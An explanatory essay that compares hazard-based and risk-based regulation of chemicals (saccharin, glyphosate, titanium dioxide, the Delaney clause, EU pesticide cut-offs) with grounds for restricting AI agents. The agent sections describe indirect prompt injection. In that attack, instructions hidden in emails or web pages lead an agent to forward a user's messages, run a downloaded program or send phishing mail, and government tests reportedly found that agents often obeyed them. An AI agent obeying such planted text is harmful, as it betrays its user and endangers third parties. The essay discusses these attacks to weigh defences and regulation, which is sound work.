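# Hazard identification versus demonstrated risk as grounds for restricting AI agents

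## Hazard, exposure and risk, in chemicals and in AI agents

A government or a company may restrict a product on the grounds of hazard or of risk. A hazard-based rule lets a regulator act because a product can cause harm. A risk-based rule requires the regulator to first estimate how much harm is likely, given how people come into contact with the product. Toxicologists, regulators and manufacturers have argued over the two standards for chemicals for decades. The same argument now applies to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line.

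When toxicologists fed rats very high doses of the artificial sweetener saccharin, the rats developed more bladder tumours than rats that got none. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) lists the regulation of saccharin among the decisions then in dispute. In a test of an AI agent, staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gave the agent ordinary office tasks and hid their own instructions in the material it had to read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the agent often followed the hidden instructions, including by downloading and running a program from an untrusted address.

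Both experiments show that a harm can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens outside the test or how severe it is. Someone still has to decide whether that evidence justifies restricting the sweetener or the agent.

### Three definitions

The World Health Organization published the standard definitions in 2004 through the International Programme on Chemical Safety, which it runs jointly with two other UN bodies. Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, quote the two central ones. A hazard is an "inherent property of an agent or situation" with the potential to cause adverse effects in whoever or whatever meets it. Risk is the probability of an adverse effect under specific circumstances of exposure. Exposure itself is the amount or concentration that reaches the target, at a given frequency and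 for a given time. That third definition appears in a box in Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards*, a position paper by European experts who favour risk-based rules. (Toxicologists use "agent" for whatever causes the effect, usually the chemical. An AI agent is an unrelated use of the word.)

The WHO's definition of risk is a little incomplete because it mentions only probability. Few people would say that a one-in-a-million chance of a headache is the same risk as a one-in-a-million chance of liver failure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an article on the future of toxicology, therefore describes risk by both the severity of each possible consequence and its likelihood. It also illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a caged tiger, which is a hazard but poses negligible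 risk. Opening the cage increases the risk, even though the tiger is the same.

Marx-Stoelting and colleagues hold that all substances can be hazardous, and that the dose determines whether anyone comes to harm. If they are right, a rule that restricts hazardous substances could apply to every substance unless it specifies which hazards count and how good the evidence for them must be.

### The four steps of risk assessment

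In its 1983 report, the National Research Council set out four steps for getting from a hazard to a risk. Congress had ordered the study after a decade of bitter disputes over chemicals that might cause cancer and other chronic diseases.

The first step is hazard identification, in which assessors establish whether exposure to a substance can raise the incidence of a condition such as cancer or birth defects. Good studies of people are the most convincing evidence, but most chemicals have none, so assessors usually rely on animal tests.

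Dose-response assessment then relates the size of the dose to the frequency of the effect. In the animal tests that the National Research Council described, one group gets the highest dose it can tolerate, another gets half of that, and a control group gets none. High doses give the test its best chance of detecting an effect, but they make it poor at measuring small risks. The largest such study at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often care about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A test on 100,000 animals would yield only one extra tumour on average if the risk were 1 in 100,000.

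Assessors fit a curve to the few data points they have and extend it down to the doses people receive. Several curves fit the same animal data about equally well but diverge at low doses, sometimes by a lot. Some scientists also objected that a very high dose can overwhelm the body's normal means of breaking a chemical down, and so cause tumours that an everyday dose would never cause. Rats and people may also process the same chemical differently.

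In the third step, exposure assessment, the assessor measures or estimates which people the substance reaches, how much of it reaches them, how often, for how long and by what route. If the chemical is not yet on the market, the assessor has to work from hypothetical exposures.

Risk characterisation estimates how often the harm will occur in a given population by combining the dose-response relation with the exposure estimate. It also states the uncertainties accumulated over the earlier steps. The WHO uses the same four steps but calls the second one hazard characterisation.

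The National Research Council's report allows an assessment to end after the first step, hazard identification, if no adverse effect is found. An agency may also stop there and regulate at once because a statute or its own policy requires it, though the toxicological findings alone don't settle that decision. Restriction on hazard alone has therefore been part of the framework from the start. The report also separates risk assessment from risk management, which is the choice among possible regulatory responses. That choice involves value judgments about what risk is acceptable and what cost of control is reasonable.

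### A worked example

Suppose the highest dose that causes no observed harm in an animal study is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Toxicologists call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level. People may be more sensitive than the test animals, and some people are more sensitive than others, so the assessor divides this dose by an uncertainty factor. The customary factor is 100, which is ten for the first difference times ten for the second. The International Programme on Chemical Safety's *Assessing Human Health Risks of Chemicals* (1994) calls the result a tolerable intake. US food additive regulations also use a factor of 100 unless evidence justifies another, according to *Safety factors to be considered* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

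The sum is short:

10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day

For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day comes to 7 milligrams a day. Suppose people in one town take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day, a tenth of the limit, and people in another take in 1 milligram per kilogram, ten times the limit. The chemical and its hazard are the same in both towns, but the risks differ.

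The second town's intake of 1 is ten times the limit but only a tenth of the dose that left the animals unharmed, so people there are not necessarily ill. The town has, however, lost most of its safety margin, which is 10 instead of the 100 the assessor wanted. The first town's margin is 1,000. The uncertainty factor allows for a pessimistic case in which people are ten times as sensitive as the animals and some people are ten times as sensitive again. For those people, an intake of 1 is equivalent to 100 in the animals, ten times the no-effect dose. In the first town the equivalent is 1, well below the no-effect dose.

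This method works only for effects that have a threshold, a dose below which they do not occur. Without a threshold, dividing the dose never makes it harmless. If risk is proportional to dose, for instance, a thousandth of the dose still carries a thousandth of the risk. For such effects, the assessor must describe the dose-response relation as well as the data allow, and somebody must decide how small a risk to accept.

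The chemical that gave the rats tumours may be of this kind, and much of the dispute is about whether it is. In 1983 the National Research Council considered thresholds for carcinogens plausible but impossible to confirm. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues say that one of the main justifications for hazard-based regulation is the assumption that certain hazards have no threshold. They argue that evidence of thresholds is accumulating even for substances that damage genes or disrupt hormones. They add that regulators can use the likelihood of harm even where no threshold exists, as some already do for carcinogens that act on genes.

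### How an AI agent works, and how an attack on it works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, says that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Coding agents write and run software, browsing agents navigate the web, and assistants handle email and calendars.

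An agent runs in a loop. Software around the model gives it the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as opening a message. The software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. The agent is vulnerable because the result arrives in the same stream of input as the instructions, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read.

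Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In the direct form, a user types the malicious instructions. In the indirect form, which is the main worry with agents, an attacker plants them in a web page, document or email that an agent may read, and needs no access to the agent itself. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A chatbot with no tools could only produce a strange reply to that email, but an email agent can send the messages.

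Security researchers call a basic, repeatable step of this kind an attack primitive. Getting an agent to obey text in an email is one such primitive, and an attacker can combine it with the agent's ability to search and send mail to steal the contents of an inbox. The same primitive can be used in many other attacks. In one of CAISI's test tasks, the planted text is an instruction to download and run a program, which an attacker could use to begin a conventional cyberattack on the user's computer.

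A proof of concept demonstrates that an attack works under conditions the researchers chose, such as the model, the tools, the wording of the planted text and the task in which the agent encounters it. CAISI used simulated settings, including an office workspace and a bank. Researchers usually summarise such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieved its aim. This rate doesn't measure how many attackers are trying the same thing on real users.

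All of these are attacks on agents, in which an outsider subverts an agent that its user deployed for an innocent purpose. Attacks by agents are different because the agent damages somebody else's system, for example by finding and exploiting a software flaw, either because a criminal told it to or because it took that route to some other goal. The Frontier Model Forum separates agent security from malicious people's use of agents to mount cyberattacks. The two kinds of attack can overlap, though. CAISI also tested planted text that directs an agent to send a phishing email to everyone its user is due to meet, so that a hijacked agent would go on to attack third parties.

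The distinction matters when choosing a restriction. A user who fears hijacking can give the agent fewer permissions, but a criminal who runs an agent for his own ends will give it all the permissions he can. Any effective limit on the criminal's agent has to come from someone else, such as the developer who controls access to the model.

### Restrictions, from mild to severe

A restriction is any measure that removes or limits an agent's abilities, permissions, users or settings. The Frontier Model Forum describes a good number of the milder measures. In rough order of how much they take away, the possibilities are:

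1. The agent must get its user's approval before a high-stakes or irreversible action.
2. The user grants access to particular tools or data for one task at a time, or runs the agent logged out, without the user's passwords and accounts.
3. The deployer runs the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and limits which outside systems it can contact.
4. The deployer removes an ability altogether, such as sending email to anyone outside an approved list.
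5. The developer or a regulator confines the agent to certain users or certain settings.
6. A regulator bans the agent, or the developer withdraws it.

The fourth rung can be selective. Some practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its user's secrets to a stranger, as in the email example. One proposal is to let agents have any two of the three, but not all three.

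Even the mildest restriction, requiring the user's approval, takes up the user's time, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people who approve requests without reading them may have only the illusion of oversight.

Chemicals law also lets regulators choose among increasingly strict measures. They can require a label, set an exposure limit, forbid particular uses or ban the substance.

### The comparison, part by part

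Applied to agents, the vocabulary of chemical risk lines up roughly as follows.

| | Chemicals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | The substance | The agent, meaning the model together with its software and tools |
| Hazard | A capacity to cause tumours or other disease | A capacity to follow planted instructions, or to exploit software flaws |
| Dose | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight | Permissions: what the agent can read and what it can do |
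| Exposure | How much reaches people, how often, for how long and by what route | How often the agent meets hostile input while it holds those permissions |
| Test for the hazard | Rats on the highest dose they can tolerate | A proof of concept under chosen conditions |
| Risk | Probability and severity of disease at a given exposure | Probability and severity of loss under given conditions of use |

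An AI agent's permissions are comparable to the dose of a chemical because they determine how much damage one successful prompt injection can do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection may have little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox with few tools. The same injection could lead to stolen data or unauthorised system changes if the agent can reach all of a user's files and stored passwords.

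Two users of the same agent can differ in exposure as much as the two towns do. One has it summarise documents from her own company, with no access to email and no way to send anything out. The other lets it read every message that strangers send him, search his whole inbox and reply without asking him. The agent is equally capable of obeying planted text in both cases, but it will seldom find any in her documents, whereas any attacker can send it some by emailing him.

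When agents carry out attacks, the people at risk are the owners of vulnerable systems, who may never have used an agent themselves. For these attacks, the exposure row should be read as how often someone's agent searches for the flaw.

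## What it takes to call something a hazard

A rule that restricts hazards needs someone to decide what counts as one. For cancer, the best-known body that does this is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which belongs to the World Health Organization. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, recount that the WHO asked the new agency for a list of agents known to cause cancer in people, and that IARC began its systematic evaluations in 1972. ("Agent" here has the toxicologist's sense, and covers occupations and habits as well as chemicals.)

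### How IARC sorts agents into groups

Anyone may nominate an agent. IARC's staff choose among the nominations based on how many people are exposed to the agent, how heavily, and whether there are enough studies to evaluate it. Exposure therefore affects which agents IARC examines, but not the verdict. IARC assembles a Working Group of scientists to reach that verdict.

The Working Group grades three streams of evidence separately: studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence, such as whether the agent damages DNA. Evidence from people or animals may be sufficient, limited or inadequate. "Limited" evidence in people means that a causal link is credible but that the scientists can't reasonably rule out chance, bias or some other cause. Mechanistic evidence may be strong, limited or inadequate. Under the rules that IARC adopted in 2019, the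 grades usually combine like this:

| Group | Meaning | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells |
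| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Weaker evidence, or strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in people |

Until 2019 IARC also had a Group 4, for agents that are probably not carcinogenic.

Evidence about how a substance causes cancer can change its hazard classification, as happened with saccharin. IARC moved it from Group 2B to Group 3 in 1999, after researchers had traced the bladder tumours in rats to a precipitate that forms in rat urine and irritates the bladder. The experiments had correctly shown that saccharin can cause tumours in rats, but they were a poor guide to its effects in people, whose urine has a different composition.

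None of these grades measures potency, meaning how much of the agent it takes to cause cancer. *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021) quotes IARC's warning that "probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance". In 2019 IARC changed the name of its programme from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards". An agent can move from Group 2B to Group 1 because better studies have appeared, without any change in the harm it does.

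### Processed meat and tobacco

Tobacco smoking is in IARC's Group 1. In October 2015 IARC added processed meat to the group, citing sufficient evidence that it causes bowel cancer. Many people took this to mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

The studies behind the decision suggest that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 15 to 30. Suppose 4 in every 100 people would get bowel cancer without eating processed meat. If all 100 ate 50 grams a day, about 4.7 would get it. Suppose 1 in 100 would get lung cancer without smoking. If all 100 smoked, 15 to 30 would get it.

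When IARC announced the decision, the WHO cited estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide. The figure for tobacco was about a million, not counting the larger number of smokers who die of heart and lung disease. These totals depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, and how much, as well as on the potency of each agent. They are estimates of risk, and nobody could have worked them out from the agents' shared Group 1 classification.

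### The glyphosate dispute

In March 2015 IARC put glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, in Group 2A. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

EFSA's conclusion, like IARC's, was about hazard, and the two bodies read the evidence differently before considering exposure. The common explanation that both could be right, because IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk, has some merit but doesn't account for this difference.

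IARC found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people. Some studies had compared the past exposures of patients with those of healthy people and linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. A large American study that followed pesticide users found no such link. EFSA called the human evidence very limited. The two agencies disagreed more about the animal evidence, which IARC judged sufficient. EFSA, with one national expert dissenting, judged that the animal studies showed no carcinogenic effect.

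Part of the disagreement was about statistics. In one mouse study, kidney carcinomas occurred in 0 of 49 males in the control group, 0 of 49 at the low dose, 1 of 50 at the middle dose and 2 of 50 at the high dose. A trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. Here it gives a probability of about 0.037 that chance alone would produce so strong a trend, which is below the customary cut-off of 0.05. A pairwise test, which compares one dosed group with the controls, gives about 0.25 for the high dose, far above that cut-off. IARC relied on trends like this one. EFSA stressed that the pairwise differences were not significant, that results were inconsistent between studies, and that the small increases appeared only at very high doses.

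IARC considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate and used only publicly available studies, whereas EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and had access to unpublished studies from manufacturers. Some of the evidence of DNA damage came from commercial products, whose other ingredients may have caused it.

EFSA did go on to assess risk. It took a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram a day that had caused no harm in rabbits, divided it by the customary 100, and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. In 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency said that it could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. The panel's position is consistent with IARC's classification, but EFSA's conclusion is much harder to reconcile with it.

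European regulators have continued to agree with EFSA. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which advises on hazard classification, found in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. The EU renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017, extended that by a year, and in November 2023 renewed it for another ten, until December 2033. Opponents have also challenged the approval system in court. According to *Fact or Fiction*, a legal commentary, one case began when the French authorities prosecuted people for damaging weedkiller products in a shop in Ariège. The defendants pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2019 that their arguments did not show that the EU's pesticide regulation was invalid.

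American courts have ruled both ways on glyphosate. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the human health part of an Environmental Protection Agency decision because the agency's finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer did not follow from its own evidence and guidelines. That dispute was also about hazard identification. Meanwhile, thousands of people who blamed the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup for their cancers sued Monsanto, many citing the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC).

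One of these cases, brought by John Durnell of Missouri, reached the Supreme Court. On June 25, 2026, the court ruled that Monsanto cannot be liable under state law for failing to put a cancer warning on Roundup's label (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks*, 2026). The ruling bars the claims behind a $1.25 million jury verdict and clears the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of the other suits (Law360, *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*). It is not a finding that glyphosate is safe, because the main question was who decides what a pesticide label says, and whether federal law overrides state claims (Johnson, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, 2026).

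### The quarrel over categories

In October 2016 the toxicologist Alan Boobis and colleagues from universities, industry and regulatory bodies published a commentary calling IARC's kind of classification "outmoded". They objected that sorting agents into carcinogens and non-carcinogens puts agents of hugely different potency, such as processed meat and mustard gas, in the same category. Food Packaging Forum's *Hazard- vs. risk-based chemicals management* quotes their list of the consequences, "health scares, costs, and diversion of public funds". Boobis and his colleagues wanted classification to consider dose and exposure as well as hazard.

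Jack de Bruijn of ECHA disagreed, replying that the EU's hazard classification had worked well and had protected people and workers for many years. ChemSec, a campaigning organisation, also disagreed. It pointed out that nobody fully knows how people use a chemical, how it spreads or where the waste goes, so a risk assessment is full of assumptions. It added that companies can delay a decision by calling for more data.

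Pearce and colleagues had already defended IARC against earlier critics in February 2015. They were more than a hundred scientists, many of whom had served on Working Groups, so they had a stake in the process but also knew it well. The critics had claimed that Working Groups overlooked weaknesses in studies and that biased members had pushed through the wrong classifications. Pearce and colleagues reviewed IARC's procedures and found these criticisms unconvincing. They argued that some scientists will disagree with some verdicts, and that this doesn't show the process has failed. They also accepted that IARC could improve, and noted that an advisory group had recently recommended changes on conflicts of interest, transparency and the systematic gathering of studies.

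This is a fair answer to a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't address the complaint that Boobis and his colleagues made a year and a half later. They would object to Group 1 even if every Working Group did its job perfectly. Pearce and colleagues agree that hazard identification can't predict the size of a cancer risk. The two sides disagree over whether publishing a hazard classification on its own is useful or dangerous. That depends largely on how other people use it, and some laws automatically impose a ban based on a classification.

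Doe and colleagues, who include Boobis, argue that "hazard" covers three different ways of coding toxicologists' findings. They are critics of hazard-based rules, and one of them works for the pesticide company Syngenta.

At Level 1, regulators decide only whether a chemical can cause a given type of harm, and they treat all those that can as equally severe and potent. The EU uses this level for chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and more recently for those that disrupt hormones.

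At Level 2, toxicologists sort chemicals into bands, typically three to five, by severity, potency or both. For skin irritation, they apply a fixed dose and grade how bad the reaction is. For acute poisoning, they grade chemicals by how small a dose kills. For damage to particular organs, they use both severity and potency, first deciding whether the harm is serious enough to count and then sorting by the dose that caused it.

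Level 3 replaces the bands with a continuous scale. Toxicologists work out a separate tolerable intake for each chemical, such as EFSA's 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for glyphosate.

Doe and colleagues put IARC's scheme at Level 1 because its groups are bands of evidence, although having several groups makes it look like Level 2. They say the same of the EU's categories for carcinogens: 1A for those known to cause cancer in people, 1B for those presumed to on the basis of animal tests, and 2 for those only suspected. The EU's guidance muddles evidence with potency. It says that chemicals that cause tumours in several organs or species tend to be more potent, and also that this pattern is strong evidence for Category 1B. Category 2 is officially for chemicals with weaker evidence, but a reader could easily conclude that it is for weaker carcinogens.

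According to the same guidance, the dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies by a factor of up to a billion from one carcinogen to another. At that extreme, a billionth of a gram of one chemical has the same effect as a gram of another. Yes-or-no coding does not record these differences in potency.

Doe and colleagues say that Level 1 would make scientific sense only for harms without a threshold, because all the chemicals that cause them would then count as equally hazardous. They concede too much, because two carcinogens without a safe dose can still differ in how fast the risk rises with dose. A potent one might cause one cancer per thousand people at a dose where a weak one causes one per billion. The better argument for yes-or-no coding is practical, since it needs less data and a company can't delay it by arguing about potency.

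They propose turning Level 1 schemes into Level 2 schemes where possible, which seems to avoid much of ChemSec's objection. Sorting carcinogens into potency bands requires dose-response data, which a good animal study supplies anyway, but it doesn't require knowing how people use the chemical or where the waste goes. Potency bands wouldn't have settled the glyphosate dispute, though, because EFSA and IARC disagreed about whether glyphosate was a carcinogen at all.

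### Titanium dioxide and the intrinsic property

EU law also requires that the hazard be intrinsic. Under the regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), a chemical counts as a carcinogen only if it has an intrinsic property to cause cancer. The word "intrinsic" is meant to separate hazard from risk. ClientEarth's *Clarifications from the Court of Justice of the EU* describes how the EU courts have drawn the same distinction under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, as the case of a white pigment showed.

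Titanium dioxide whitens paint, plastics, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French authorities proposed that the EU classify it as a Category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred the weaker Category 2, and the European Commission followed the committee. According to the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the classification covered only powder in which at least 1% of the material consists of particles no more than 10 micrometres across, small enough to breathe in. The Commission added in a note that the cancer hazard arises when someone inhales enough dust to significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear particles.

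Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued. In November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, annulled the classification for two reasons.

One concerned a 1995 study in which Heinrich and colleagues reported lung tumours in 32 of 100 rats that had breathed very fine titanium dioxide dust for up to two years, against 1 of 217 controls. Rats' lungs can clear only so much dust. If the dose overwhelmed them, a condition called lung overload, the tumours might be weak evidence of what titanium dioxide does at lower doses. The French authorities had themselves considered the study unreliable, partly because it used a single, excessive dose, according to DLA Piper's *EU court annuls regulation on titanium dioxide*. ECHA's committee calculated the overload, found it acceptable and relied on the study.

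The calculation turned on how much room the dust took up in the lungs:

volume = mass ÷ density

The committee used the density of single particles of titanium dioxide. But very fine particles clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense than the particles themselves. If the clumps were half as dense, for example, the same mass of dust would take up twice the volume, and the overload would be worse than the committee thought. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) explains that the judges found the committee's conclusion implausible for this reason.

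The other reason was that the hazard was not intrinsic. CLP doesn't define "intrinsic", so the General Court read it literally, as referring to the "properties which a substance has in and of itself". The tumours arose only when particles of a certain form and size were numerous enough to overload the lungs. The committee itself had described the toxicity as not intrinsic "in a classical sense". The court decided that this ruled out the classification. It added that other poorly soluble dusts that are otherwise not very toxic have the same effect, which suggests that the problem is such dust in general rather than titanium dioxide itself.

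The argument from quantity is weak. Practically every poison needs a sufficient dose, and if that made a hazard extrinsic, hardly any would be left to classify. The argument from other dusts is better, but it isn't decisive either. According to the French proposal, published as ECHA's *CLH Report for Titanium Dioxide*, the main mechanism suggested for the cancers depends on the fact that titanium dioxide dissolves poorly. Solubility is surely something a substance has in and of itself, even if it shares it with others. (A similar puzzle arises over whether an AI agent's weakness to planted text belongs to the model or to the way someone has set it up.)

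France and the Commission appealed. BfR, Germany's federal risk assessment institute, noted that the classification stayed in force during the appeal. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the judgment. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025) quotes her view that intrinsic properties should include "hazards emanating from a specific form, physical state, characteristic or use". On her reading, a hazard that appears only at high levels of inhalation can still be intrinsic, and excluding it would defeat the regulation's aim of protecting health.

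On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment, but on narrower grounds. The Court's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) states that the General Court went too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that is a scientific question. The annulment still stood because ECHA's committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. According to Fieldfisher's account of the judgment, nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had properly considered the clumping when it chose its density figure. An authority may therefore reach its own view of uncertain science, but it has to be able to show a court that it considered the relevant factors.

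The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, calls the ruling contradictory and fears that it will encourage industry to challenge more classifications. The complaint is understandable, but asking why the experts never explained their choice of density is different from choosing the density for them.

The Court of Justice did not rule on the meaning of "intrinsic", because the General Court had discussed it only for the sake of completeness and it could not decide the appeal. The General Court's narrow reading still stands, but the annulment didn't depend on it, an Advocate General has argued against it at length, and the Court of Justice remains free to reject it. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm on the winning side, is therefore probably too confident when it maintains that the reading "remains valid" and may influence how courts interpret other undefined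 terms in CLP.

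## How much evidence chemicals law demands before a restriction

One sound animal study is enough to ban a product under some chemicals laws, while others require a regulator to estimate how many people will die, work out what the alternatives cost and show that no milder measure would be enough. The American and European rules below are ordered from the least evidence required to the most. A rule modelled on the Delaney clause, the strictest of them, would bar an AI agent as soon as one researcher hijacked it in a proper test, whereas a rule modelled on the old US chemicals statute could leave the same agent on sale for decades while the regulator completed this analysis.

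### Hazard alone: the Delaney clause

In 1958 the US Congress made food companies show that a new additive was safe before they could use it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, wanted an absolute rule for cancer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney complained that this had opened a door to carcinogens that "should be slammed shut and locked". Congress did not pass his bill but put its main sentence into the new law, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Les v. Reilly* (9th Cir. 1992). Under that sentence, known as the Delaney clause, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, or in other appropriate tests. Scientists had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe level for a carcinogen.

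The FDA still has to judge whether a test was appropriate and whether it showed cancer. If both are true, it must ban the additive, regardless of the size of the risk or the additive's benefits. Congress made an exception for drugs and feed for farm animals, which may contain a carcinogen if inspectors find no residue of it in the meat. Even under this exception, the FDA can't allow a residue it has detected on the ground that the risk is insignificant.

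Regulators tried more than once to read an exception for trivial risks into the law. The FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics and drugs after estimating that one of them would cause cancer in at most 1 user in 19 billion. The D.C. Circuit still overturned the approvals in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the limits for pesticides in food, made the next attempt in October 1988. It listed four pesticides as carcinogens but kept the rules that allowed them in processed food: benomyl on raisins and tomato products, mancozeb on raisins and in cereal flours and bran, phosmet in cottonseed oil, and trifluralin in mint oils. It argued that the risk was *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter under the law.

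The EPA's best argument was that a literal reading gave perverse results. The agency could set limits for pesticides on raw food, and the clause applied to pesticides only when processing pushed the residue above the raw limit. Suppose the limit on grapes is 1 part per million and drying raises the residue to 3. The pesticide is then illegal in raisins if it causes cancer even very weakly, while a much more potent carcinogen is legal in grape juice if it stays below its limit. Osteen, in *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, describes the same inconsistency more generally, with some US pesticide decisions weighing risks against costs and alternatives while others considered only risk.

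The Ninth Circuit held that the clause was clear, that Congress had meant it to be rigid, and that "if there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct". It did not defend the rule as sensible policy. The EPA then withdrew its approvals and, in *Benomyl, Trifluralin, Mancozeb, and Phosmet; Revocation of Certain Food Additive Regulations* (1994), turned down requests to put the withdrawal on hold. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and applied a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" to them instead, but left the clause in place for dyes and other additives.

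That is why the FDA had to ban Red No. 3, a cherry-red food dye, in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Two feeding studies, published together by Borzelleca and colleagues in 1987, found thyroid tumours in male rats whose diet was up to 4% dye. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not get the tumours. The dye seems to cause them by raising a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to that hormone than people are. The FDA concluded that the tumours were of limited relevance to humans.

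The FDA also assessed the risk of Red No. 3. The dose that did not disturb the rats' thyroid hormones was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the highest intake among consumers was about 0.25. The FDA gives the margin between them as 210, though dividing its two figures gives about 143. Both margins exceed the customary 100. The agency stated that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard, but revoked its approval "as a matter of law". Food companies have until January 15, 2027 to stop using it, and makers of swallowed medicines have another year.

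So the clause is stricter than a rule against hazards to people. IARC downgraded saccharin once scientists understood why it gave rats tumours, but the FDA could not use the same kind of evidence to keep the dye approved.

A strict rule can also be slow to take effect. The FDA accepted in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, and ended its use in cosmetics. The dye's approval for food was separate and more permanent, and the FDA did not act on it until the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned for its removal. Red No. 3 therefore remained legal in sweets and other food for about 35 years after it was banned from lipstick and other cosmetics.

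### Hazard with a narrow exception: the EU's pesticide cut-offs

The EU's pesticide law has a similar rule, with a few exceptions. Regulation 1107/2009, which has applied since June 2011, requires companies to pass cut-off criteria before anyone assesses the risk. Chakraborty (2012) calls these "hazard triggers" in *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate*. The EU will not approve a pesticide's active substance if it falls into Category 1A or 1B for causing cancer, damaging genes or harming reproduction. It also will not approve substances that disrupt hormones, or those that persist in the environment and also build up in living things or are toxic to them beyond certain limits.

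Category 2, for suspected hazards, doesn't trigger the cut-off, so the choice between Categories 1B and 2 matters a great deal. This is partly why glyphosate's classification was so important. If ECHA had put it in Category 1B for cancer and the Commission had agreed, the cut-off would have applied regardless of what daily intake EFSA thought safe.

A company can avoid some of the cut-offs by showing that people's exposure will be negligible. This exception covers carcinogens, substances toxic to reproduction and hormone disruptors, but not substances that damage genes. Under the regulation, exposure counts as negligible only if farmers use the product in a closed system, or in some other way that excludes contact with people, and residues in food do not exceed a default limit, normally 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. This is a test of exposure rather than risk, because it does not take the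 substance's potency into account. In 2016 the Commission proposed changing "negligible exposure" to "negligible risk" for hormone disruptors, which would have let companies argue that a larger exposure was harmless. It dropped the proposal after objections.

The EU may still approve some of these substances for up to five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plant health. This exception does not cover the carcinogens that the EU considers most clearly dangerous.

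Mancozeb, a fungicide and one of the four pesticides in the American case, shows how the cut-offs work. Farmers sprayed it on potatoes and vines in open fields, so it was unlikely to pass a test written for closed systems. In December 2020 the Commission refused to renew its approval, citing its classification as toxic to reproduction in Category 1B and evidence that it disrupts hormones. The Commission also cited estimates that spraying would expose people to more than the safe level. A risk-based rule might therefore have led to the same decision, but after a longer argument about the estimates.

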